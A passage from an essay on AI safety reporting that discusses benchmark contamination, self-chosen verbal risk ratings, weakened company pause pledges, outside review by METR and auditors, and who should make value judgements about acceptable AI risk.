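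Vidgen and colleagues warn that public test prompts may end up in the data that developers use to train models, and that developers could deliberately optimise for them. A model could then score well despite serious weaknesses. MLCommons published its trial prompts but considered withholding a random part of later versions, or delaying their release. Hidden prompts are harder for developers to optimise for but also harder for outsiders to check, so the publisher has to earn trust another way, such as by letting an independent auditor inspect them.

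A company that chooses both the words in a verbal safety rating and their meanings can rate itself well without manipulating any data. Companies can also change their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain limits, which reviewers called "moving goalposts". Numerical limits don't prevent such changes, but they make them easier to see.

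A company can also easily understate the probability of a rare disaster. If it reported a 1-in-1,000 annual risk as 1 in 100,000, it would probably not be found out for centuries. Like the estimates of cyberattack damage, such figures are therefore mainly useful for showing the reasoning behind them.

Outsiders can check the reasoning behind a verbal rating, too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR had access to some unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But when a rating has no number, a reviewer who rejects it has no clear way to express how much higher the risk might be.

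Secrecy limits any audit. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research is whether AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress, which Anthropic judges by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace. This threshold is fairly definite, but Anthropic withholds some of its measurements for competitive reasons. For its update on Mythos Preview, the company planned to show the withheld passages to some external reviewers and ask whether the omissions were appropriate. A safety index could similarly let an auditor inspect its reviewers' confidential grades.

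### Who answers for the value judgements

Every form of report involves choices that evidence can't settle, such as how to weight the indicators in a composite score or which harms to give a probability. Even in a profile, the publisher chooses which results to leave out.

The institute behind the AI Safety Index is accountable for weighting the six domains equally, but outsiders cannot question a reviewer about the weights within a domain. The Systemic Risk Index lets users set some weights to match their own priorities but gives them no help in choosing them. Most users will probably keep the defaults, so the designers are still responsible for the scores that most people see.

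Mougan and colleagues, some of whom work at the European AI Office, accept that better measurement will not remove such judgements. They argue that no single metric can capture how informative a safety test is, so a regulator choosing between tests has to compare them on several measures and then judge whether the remaining differences matter. European law requires the regulator's demands to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Courts can review those demands, although they leave regulators some discretion on complex technical questions. A regulator that sets a threshold for AI risk therefore has to give reasons in public.

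When a company rates its own risk as "low" and also decides that this is low enough, it makes two judgements that would be better left to different bodies. Technical experts can estimate how likely a harm is and defend their evidence, while a public authority decides how much of that risk other people should have to bear.
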